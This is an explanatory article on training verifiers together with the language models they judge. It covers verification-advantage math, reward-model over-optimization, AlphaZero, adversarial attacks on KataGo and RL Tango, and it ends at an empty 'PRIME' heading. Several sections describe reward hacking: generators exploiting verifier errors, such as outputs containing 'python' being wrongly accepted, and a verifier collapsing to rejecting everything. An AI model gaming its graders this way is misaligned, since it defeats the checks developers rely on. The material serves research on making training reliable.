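# Training verifiers together with the models they check

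## Why a model's ability to check limits its ability to improve

Developers train large language models partly on text the models wrote. A model answers a question several times, a judge picks out the good answers, training makes answers like those more probable, and the updated model answers again. This loop appeals to developers because human graders are expensive and the most capable models have no stronger model to grade them.

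When a model trains on answers it has sampled, the useful information comes from the judge's choice of which answers to keep. If the judge can't distinguish a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, training won't improve the model and may make it worse. A judge can also become inadequate as the model improves and its mistakes get subtler. Verifier co-training methods address this by training the judge along with the model.

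The generator is the model, or the role a model plays, that produces answers, proofs, programs or moves. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it the policy. The verifier is the model or role that judges these outputs. Some verifiers rely on an anchor, a source of truth outside both roles, such as the rules of a game, a known answer, the result of running a program or a human grade. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the output. A verifier's true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Data is on-policy when it is sampled from the current generator rather than an older or different one.

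### From verdicts to training

In reinforcement learning, each output receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the generator to make high-reward outputs more probable. When the reward comes from a learned model, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting generator, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions of the current and starting generators. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the generator near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety.

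Many of the methods that co-train a verifier use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a verifier accepts four outputs out of ten, each accepted output scores about +1.22 and each rejected one about −0.82, and training makes the accepted outputs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the verifier accepts all ten, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The formula doesn't account for whether the verifier's decisions are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes.

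Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. In a self-improvement loop, the verifier decides which output in each pair is preferred.

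### The verification advantage

How much can a model gain from its own verdicts? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the quantity a formal definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a generator f. A verifier g scores each output, and a weighting rule turns the scores into weights, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Reweighting the outputs of f in this way gives a new distribution, and the verification advantage is the difference in average quality:

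advantage(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Papers call this the generation–verification gap. When f and g are the same model, it measures how much the model can improve by checking its own outputs. One round of training fits the generator to the reweighted distribution, so the round's true gain equals the advantage, give or take the error in fitting.

Suppose 40% of a generator's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Accepted right answers make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of all answers, and accepted wrong answers make up 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Of the accepted answers, 0.36 / 0.54, or 67%, are right, which is 27 percentage points higher than before filtering. If the false-positive rate rises from 30% to 90%, accepted wrong answers make up 0.54 of all answers, and only 40% of accepted answers are right. Filtering then gives no improvement, even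 though the verifier still accepts 90% of the right answers.

In general, with a share p of right answers, a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F, the advantage is

p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

and its sign is the sign of T − F. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same difference at work inside GRPO. In their idealized model, the average score of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by T − F divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore improves the model when T exceeds F, stalls when they are equal and makes the model worse when F is larger. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python under artificially corrupted rewards, and the accuracy curves changed direction at the predicted point.

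The advantage a model gets from filtering its own answers has to be measured, because intuition about which tasks are easy to check predicts it poorly. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models and had each model grade its own. On mathematics questions, the smallest models gained almost nothing however they were asked for a verdict, although they got some questions right. As a share of the room left for improvement, the advantage grew with pre-training compute. Only the largest models gained anything on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, even though checking a filled grid is far easier than filling one. For a model with 72 billion parameters, filtering raised Sudoku accuracy from about 9% to 26%. On trivia questions, the advantage stayed below one point at every size, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either.

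That explanation for trivia needs qualifying, because *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that eight open models fine-tuned on invented facts could verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap closed as both abilities saturated. Both findings can hold because the teams ran different tests. Davidson's team mainly tested models on recognizing answers that a user might propose, while Song's team tested them on their own guesses. Self-improvement depends on the second kind of checking, which is harder because a model's wrong guesses already seem plausible to it.

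Song's team also ran the loop repeatedly on models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and at every size the advantage fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The outputs also became less varied, and the chance that at least one of many samples was right fell. The team suspects that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers, so training eliminated them.

### Why a fixed verifier runs out

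A separate verifier with its own source of information avoids part of this problem, but if it stays fixed while the generator trains, it fails for two reasons.

As a generator trains, its outputs move away from those the verifier was trained on. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and found that the errors of strong generators were much harder to detect than those of weak ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one reference-free verifier accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak generators and 83% from strong ones. These false-positive rates are close to the two in the worked example, where replacing 30% with 83% shrinks the 27-point advantage to 2 points. Nobody has yet tracked a single generator through training in this way, so these comparisons between different generators show what may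 happen to a fixed verifier but not how quickly.

A verifier's good score on a standard test set is weak evidence that it will catch its own generator's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make, so it has to be tested on that generator's own mistakes.

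The other reason is that training searches for outputs that score well, and these include outputs that the verifier overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of outputs to train smaller, imperfect reward models, then optimized a generator against each small model and tracked the large model's score. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

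The curves fit formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. When the generator samples many outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the true score follows d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Under reinforcement learning, it follows d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the judge, and bigger judges trained on more data allowed more optimization before the true score fell. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though the team warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

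Gains from more data grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Doubling the useful divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their theory assumes that comparisons are not chosen based on earlier results, an assumption that retraining the judge on fresh outputs relaxes.

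Over-optimization also shows that a verifier's effect on training depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test by only about 4 points. Errors that the generator can trigger at will can do much more damage. A verifier that wrongly accepted outputs containing the word "python" left a model at 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with a clean verifier, though the model did not exploit a version of the error that fired only half the time. So T − F can be high before training and still be a poor predictor of the result at the end of the run.

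*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the process directly in experiments that trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against deliberately damaged verifiers while an exact verifier separately scored every output. One over-accepting verifier lowered true reward in every replication run, and a second did more harm. The damage is easy to miss without an exact verifier because the training curve looks fine. Idealized training always raises the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that this rise can occur whether the model is producing more correct outputs or more incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.

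### Co-training and joint drift

If a fixed verifier becomes less reliable as the generator changes, the obvious remedy is to keep training it. Co-training updates the generator and verifier in the same process, either simultaneously or in turns. *DeepSeekMath* includes an early version. After a phase of reinforcement learning, its developers retrained the reward model on the generator's new outputs, mixed in 10% of older data, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Two such rounds improved results, with most of the gain in the first. PRIME, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), continually updates its step-by-step reward model using answers that an outside check has graded.

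Gao and colleagues also estimated how much retraining the judge should help. If a generator covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained judge for each, their formula predicts a true score βd log k higher than with a single judge. This projection rests on simplifying assumptions, including that each new judge is as good as the first, and it must break down for large k. Still, it suggests that retraining has to be repeated. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, reaches the same conclusion. Training moves the outputs toward the region where the verifier is wrong, so a correction made once no longer holds after the next round.

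Co-training carries its own risk, joint drift, in which the generator and verifier come to agree with each other while both move away from the truth. For example, if both learn to treat a long, confident derivation as a sign of correctness, the verifier accepts more and more answers and disagreement between the two disappears, while the share of right answers falls. Nothing inside the training loop detects the problem. Whether a run goes well depends on whether the verifier's updates include information from outside the pair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls for either outside preference data or an adversarial set-up in which the verifier trains specifically against the generator's exploits. The adversarial set-up looks like the weaker safeguard on its own, because somebody still has to establish that a suspected exploit is real.

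### Three ways to arrange the two roles

Developers can train the generator and the verifier as two separate models. RL Tango, one of about forty verifier designs listed in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), trains both together by reinforcement learning. Two models need more memory and computation than one, but their errors can differ. They may not differ much, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

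Alternatively, one model can both answer and judge, using a different prompt for each. All its parameters are shared, so whatever it learns about solving problems is available when it judges. That matters because Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve problems better generally also verify better. However, a misconception behind a wrong answer is likely to be present when the same model checks that answer.

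The last arrangement, used in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, is one network with two output heads. A shared body processes the input, one head gives probabilities for the next word or move, and the other gives a single number estimating how good the position or answer is. Producing the number takes little compute, but it comes without written reasons that a person or another model could examine.

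## AlphaZero: choosing moves and judging positions, both learned from game results

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a verifier can be trained on results that are certain. DeepMind used such results to train two programs that learned to choose moves and judge positions at the same time. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero, a more general version of the same algorithm, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both started from random play and used no human games.

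DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which merged the two into a single network. Given a position, the network outputs a list p of move probabilities and a number v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The p output is the generator, and the program could play a game with it alone by always choosing the most probable move. The v output is the verifier, and a search that looks ahead uses it to compare the positions to which different moves lead.

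### How the search chooses

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, or passes through the tree, before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and N_total is the sum of N over all moves from the position. Q(a) is the average of v over the positions those simulations reached, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the new v to the average for each move along the path.

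Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with network probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After nine simulations, the search has tried A six times, B twice and C once, with average values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With c = 1, the scores are 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.36 for A, 0.3 + 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.60 for B and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.65 for C. The tenth simulation therefore tries C, the move the network rated least likely. If v is 0.7 at the new position, C's average rises to 0.6 and the search tries C again, but if v is −0.3, the average falls to 0.1 and the search tries B next.

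When the simulations end, the share that tried each move gives an improved set of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move.

### What one game teaches

The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw.) Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the following loss on positions sampled from recent games:

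(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the prediction was from the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to give each move the same probability the search did. The last penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting.

Suppose 100 simulations divide 20, 20 and 60 among the three moves, so π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The network predicted v = 0.2, and the program plays C and eventually wins, so z = 1. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the policy term is 1.72. A gradient step of size 0.1, applied directly to v and to the raw scores behind p, raises v from 0.2 to 0.36 and moves p from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.589, 0.304, 0.107). The sum of the two terms falls from 2.36 to 2.09. A real step changes the weights, so it also changes the outputs for other positions.

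If the program had lost, v would have dropped to −0.04, but p would have changed in the same way, because the result of a game is not part of the policy's target. The result corrects v, a more accurate v improves later searches, and those searches correct p. The anchor therefore corrects the verifier first, and the generator learns from the verifier's judgements.

To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games once its value estimates fell below a threshold, so its own judgment, rather than the rules, decided those results. If the verifier wrongly gave up on a good position, the resulting loss could have reinforced its mistake. The team therefore disabled resignation in 10% of games and played them to the end. They used these games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would occur in games the program could have won.

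### How much the search adds

AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games.

After the longer run, Silver and colleagues rated the network alone, without search, at 3,055 on the Elo scale and the full program at 5,185. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games, so the full program's 2,130-point lead means it would win practically every game against the network alone. The network alone was roughly level with the first AlphaGo (3,144), which had beaten the European champion in 2015.

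This gap is the game-playing counterpart of the verification advantage. It was still very large after 29 million games, whereas Song and colleagues' language models, trained on their own verdicts, lost almost all of their advantage within two or three rounds. The comparison is loose because DeepMind reported the gap only at the end of the run, so we can't tell whether it was growing or shrinking. The full program also had five seconds per move, while the network alone had a single evaluation, and some of the gain comes from looking ahead with exact rules rather than from the quality of v. Still, there is good reason for the gap to last, because as p catches up with π, the next search starts from better proposals and a better v, and still looks many moves further ahead than the network does.

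The team trained separate and combined networks for the two roles on the same set of self-play games. Combining the roles in one network made move prediction slightly less accurate but v more accurate, and it raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. The team credited this partly to faster computation but mainly to the common representation that the network had to learn for both tasks.

In AlphaGo Zero, each updated network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, simplified the training loop by dropping this test and always using the latest network. The resulting program, AlphaZero, still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In 100-game matches, it beat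 the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Its learned policy and learned judge let it search selectively. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

These matches test a program against opponents who are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained opponents to look for mistakes by KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains in the AlphaZero style. The attacking program, or adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

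The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by luring KataGo, playing without search, into passing while KataGo's territory still contained enemy stones that a human would treat as dead but the computer rules did not. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The team blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained again.

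The second adversary exploited a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. Training the adversary for this "cyclic" attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human playing normally. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, even though it loses to human amateurs.

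In the games KataGo lost, its value output typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The value output, acting as the verifier, was accepting losing positions, and search corrected it only when the capture was few enough moves ahead for the search to reach.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the leading Korean professional Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone head start from KataGo in a July 2026 match, lost the first game heavily and won the second by four and a half points with careful conventional play, as the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*. The program versions differ, but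 the contrast gives an idea of how large the flaw in KataGo's judgement was.

### Trying to train the weakness away

The rules of Go determine the exact result of every game, so the obvious repair is to play more games that contain the problem. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang's team retrained it against the repaired network.

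In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of the same defence and tested two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against the latest adversary. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer, in case the architecture was causing the mistake.

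| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Same, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
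| Same, to May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine alternating rounds | Last adversary, retrained | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine alternating rounds | New cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine alternating rounds | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

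The defences increased the computation needed for an attack and made deeper search more useful. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. But every defended program still lost most of its games to a new attack at a realistic search setting, and training the attacks usually took a small fraction of the computation used to train the program.

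The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to co-training. It resembles the adversarial set-up that Wang, Tian and colleagues recommend for countering reward hacking, with the advantage over language tasks that the rules of Go determine whether a suspected exploit is real. Each round produced a KataGo that beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time, given enough search. The next adversary then won with a ring of a different size, or with different stones inside it. Humans see these variations as almost the same and can defend against them equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned each one separately without learning the general fact about rings. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many variations training could cover.

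There is little later evidence on whether the weakness persists. KataGo's training site listed more than 106 million training games by late 2026, and in August 2026 the project began generating its self-play games with transformer networks. Given the transformer result in the table, this change alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. That same month Ke Jie, a Chinese winner of eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even when they give the program a nine-stone handicap. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remark in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) but showed no game to support it.

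### Why exact results left the mistake in place

Training minimizes the average of (z − v)² over positions from self-play. For a position that self-play reaches often, the best v is the average result from there. If the player to move wins 70 games out of 100 and loses the other 30, the average of z is 0.4, and training pushes v towards 0.4. If self-play never reaches a position, its v depends entirely on how the network generalizes from other positions, and there are no results from that position to correct a wrong value.

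This happened to one KataGo network without any adversary. The developer trained it for several months almost entirely on 9-by-9 games. The release note, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, warns that the network's evaluations on the 19-by-19 board became worse and drifted well away from fair. The game results used in training were exact, but almost none came from 19-by-19 games.

The gap in coverage for cyclic groups probably sustains itself, because both sides in self-play use the same network. If v wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the opponent's search finds no advantage in attacking it, so the ring survives and the result appears to confirm the judgement. AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that the search might try any move, but it can still reject a move that v rates badly, and capturing a large ring takes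 a long series of such moves. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because they found that the weakness survives a change of architecture, though they haven't shown that a different training scheme would remove it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which is more likely to produce the missing positions.

Even for positions that self-play visits, z records who won that game, which may not be who would have won with perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) measured this difference in games small enough for a computer to solve exactly. An AlphaZero-style program trained on Connect Four played against itself. In 117 of the 814 positions that were lost against perfect play (14.4%), the player to move went on to win because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. Training on such games would train v to rate those positions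 as good.

The same team then added the exact solver's preferred moves to the training targets. In Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing blocks from a rectangle, this raised agreement with the solver on a 10-by-11 board from 47% of moves to 100% in complete games from the normal start. On 35 positions reached by random moves, agreement was only 83%, so the program still made errors in positions it rarely visited, even though the solver's moves were always correct. These experiments were small, with three training runs for each setting, but they separate the problem of results that depend on weak play from the problem of positions that training doesn't reach. The two are hard to tell apart at KataGo's size.

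### What language tasks lack

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. AlphaGo Zero used those rules to generate the positions in its search and to score the final board. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, but that method gives no definite score if they stop early, so DeepMind trained with a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any board. Nobody has an equivalent rule for a proof written in ordinary language or a summary of a research field, so z has to come from something less complete, such as a known answer or a human grade, and can be wrong for the output being graded.

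Game results are also free, and unlike a grader's opinion of an essay, they can't change later. The longer AlphaGo Zero run used 29 million games, so human graders paid one dollar per verdict would have cost $29 million.

AlphaZero's search carries over only partly to language models. A language model can compute exactly what its text will be after each possible next word, so it can build a tree of continuations. However, it has tens of thousands of choices at each step, compared with at most 362 in Go, and something still has to judge the texts at the ends of the branches. If the model acts in the world by sending messages or running experiments, it has to predict the results because it can't compute them.

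Self-play between equals is also hard to reproduce. In Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player who can see a weakness in the opponent always gains by exposing it. Developers often replace the two equal players with a challenger that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that this game can stall. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds at a particular low rate, and a sufficiently capable challenger can hold it at that rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful. The paper proposes tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting how much self-play the models do.

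## RL Tango: a solver and a step-by-step verifier trained on known answers

When a mathematics question has a known answer, a program compares the language model's final answer with the answer key and returns 1 or 0. Like the result of a game of Go, this score comes only at the end, so it doesn't show which step caused a solution to fail. AlphaZero addresses this problem in games with its value output, which learns from final results to judge positions along the way. *RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, describes a similar approach for language models, in which a second model learns from the answer key alone to judge every step of a solution in writing.

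### How the two models train

The generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on a larger model's solutions to 113,000 problems so it would write its reasoning in marked steps. The verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size that is weaker at mathematics but accepts longer inputs. It receives the question and the solution but not the correct answer. It analyzes each step, labels it "correct" or "incorrect", and then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

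The generator earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. If its solution has K steps, it also gains 1/K for each step the verifier accepts and loses 1/K for each step it rejects. Dividing by K stops the generator from earning more simply by splitting its work into more steps.

Training turns the two rewards into separate scores. For the answer-key reward, GRPO compares the five solutions sampled for each question in the usual way. For the step rewards, it pools all the steps in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token (a word or part of a word) then gets the sum of these normalized rewards for its own step and every later one. The token's final score is

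(1 − α) × answer-key score + α × step score

Suppose a group has only two solutions, each with two steps. The first solution is right, and the verifier accepts both steps. The second is wrong, and the verifier accepts its first step and rejects its second. The answer-key scores are +1 and −1. The step rewards of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 after normalization, so the wrong solution's first step scores 0.58 − 1.73 = −1.15 and its second scores −1.73. With α = 0.1, the starting value for GRPO, the combined scores for these two steps are −1.02 and −1.07. Training pushes slightly harder against the rejected step, but most of each combined score comes from the answer key. As training continues, α decays to 0.001, and the difference between the two steps almost disappears.

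The verifier matters much more when all five answers are wrong, because the answer-key scores are then all zero and the generator can learn only from the step scores. This may help explain why the largest relative gains came on the hardest competition problems, though the team did not test this explanation.

The verifier earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nothing checks its verdicts on individual steps, so training can improve them only to the extent that accurate step verdicts help it reach the right final verdict.

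An example in the paper shows how loose this connection can be. The problem is to find how many integers n make the square root of (log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3) a real number. The generator answered 1,000 after 17 steps, but the right answer is 901. The verifier accepted the first ten steps, rejected the other seven and concluded that the solution was wrong, which earns the full reward for correctness. Some of its objections were sound, and it corrected the sign of the fraction on two intervals. But it also objected to counting n = 1, which belongs in the total. Training would reward this mistaken objection along with the sound ones.

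Because the answer key covers only final answers, the verifier is rewarded for accepting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step.

Before the generator starts learning, the verifier trains alone for 40 steps to learn the format and reach reasonable accuracy. The two models then take turns, with three generator updates for every verifier update, because the generator improves more slowly. Each verifier update uses new solutions from the current generator. Training uses 455,000 questions with known answers and needs no human grading of solution steps.

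The team reduces α over time to limit reward hacking. This also protects against joint drift, because late training depends almost entirely on the answer key. But the experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a generator could safely keep optimizing against the co-trained verifier's step verdicts over a long run.

### The collapse to "always incorrect"

Early in training, most of the generator's solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right. With ordinary GRPO, RL Tango's verifier quickly began doing this.

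Suppose 80% of solutions are wrong. A verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time, so it gets more reward than one that examines the work and correctly judges 70% of both the correct and the incorrect solutions. Rejecting everything makes the false-positive and true-positive rates both zero, so the verdicts contain no information. The collapse is also hard to reverse, because a group of identical verdicts gives GRPO no training signal about correctness.

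To fix this, the team multiplies the verifier's scores by one factor for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Each factor is inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of solutions of that kind in recent batches. When wrong solutions outnumber right ones by four to one, each right solution counts twice as much as a wrong one. A verifier that rejects everything then earns about 67% of the weighted reward, while the one that examines the work still earns 70%. The reweighting only halves the imbalance in this example, but the verifier's score on the training data rose steadily when the team used it.

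*CoVerRL* (2026) reports the same collapse in a system without an answer key, and prevents it partly by training the verifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

### Results with 7-billion-parameter models

After fine-tuning, the generator averaged 25.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training it for 200 steps with plain GRPO raised the average to 37.0%, and the same number of generator steps with Tango raised it to 46.1%. Adding Tango to two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave almost the same improvement, from 37.2% to 46.7% and from 37.1% to 46.9%. On four tests outside mathematics, covering logic, code, common sense and tables, the average was 57.6% with plain GRPO and 61.1% with Tango.

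Some of the benchmarks are very small. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, but with 30 problems that means six right answers instead of three. The rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and the agreement between the three algorithms are better evidence.

Tango reached plain GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 in 60 generator steps, compared with 200 for GRPO. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller, because Tango also needed about 20 verifier updates and the 40-step warm-up, and its verifier had to write out a judgement of every solution.

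The team tested the trained verifier on ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which annotators marked the reasoning errors. The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones, so a verifier that rejects everything scores zero. The table compares Tango's verifier with general models prompted to act as critics and with Skywork-PRM-7B, a model built to grade steps.

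| Model | GSM8K (school level) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (instruction-tuned) | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Tango's verifier | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (instruction-tuned) | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

In 2025, Tango's verifier had the highest average score of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models the team compared. On the two hardest sets, it also beat a mathematics model ten times its size. But it still scored below 40 on those sets, so many of its step verdicts on competition problems must have been wrong. It was probably wise to give those verdicts a small and shrinking weight.

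The comparison with plain GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of co-training, because Tango also adds a second model and step rewards. To separate these effects, the team used a much simpler task.

### Freezing one of the two models

In the simpler task, the generator reads a list of words and joins their last letters, one word per step. A program can compute the correct result of every step, so the team could directly measure how accurate the verifier's step verdicts were. The generator and the verifier each had 1.5 billion parameters. A few dozen fine-tuning updates on lists of two to four words taught them the format. Reinforcement learning then used lists of up to ten words, and the test used lists of up to twelve.

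When both models trained, the generator reached the highest accuracy of the four set-ups. The verifier's final verdicts and its judgments of individual steps both improved, although its reward depended only on the final verdict and the format.

When the generator stayed fixed, the verifier improved at first but soon levelled off. The team attributes this to a fixed generator no longer supplying new kinds of reasoning to learn from. *V1* (2026) provides related evidence from programming, where a model that learned to verify its own current outputs did better than one that learned from outputs collected before training.

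When the verifier stayed fixed, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps because the verifier's step verdicts were misleading. It began to improve as α shrank and the reward came mostly from the answer key, but it still finished below plain GRPO, which used no verifier.

The letter task gives good evidence that rewards for final verdicts can teach a model to judge steps. But it is a favourable case, because one wrong letter normally makes the final answer wrong, so checking the final answer against the key shows a lot about the steps. In mathematics, a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, through a later correction or by luck.

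The fixed verifier had learned little more than the output format, so the experiment shows only that a bad verifier can be worse than none. It didn't test a good verifier that stays fixed while the generator keeps training.

### PRIME: co-training by supervised learning

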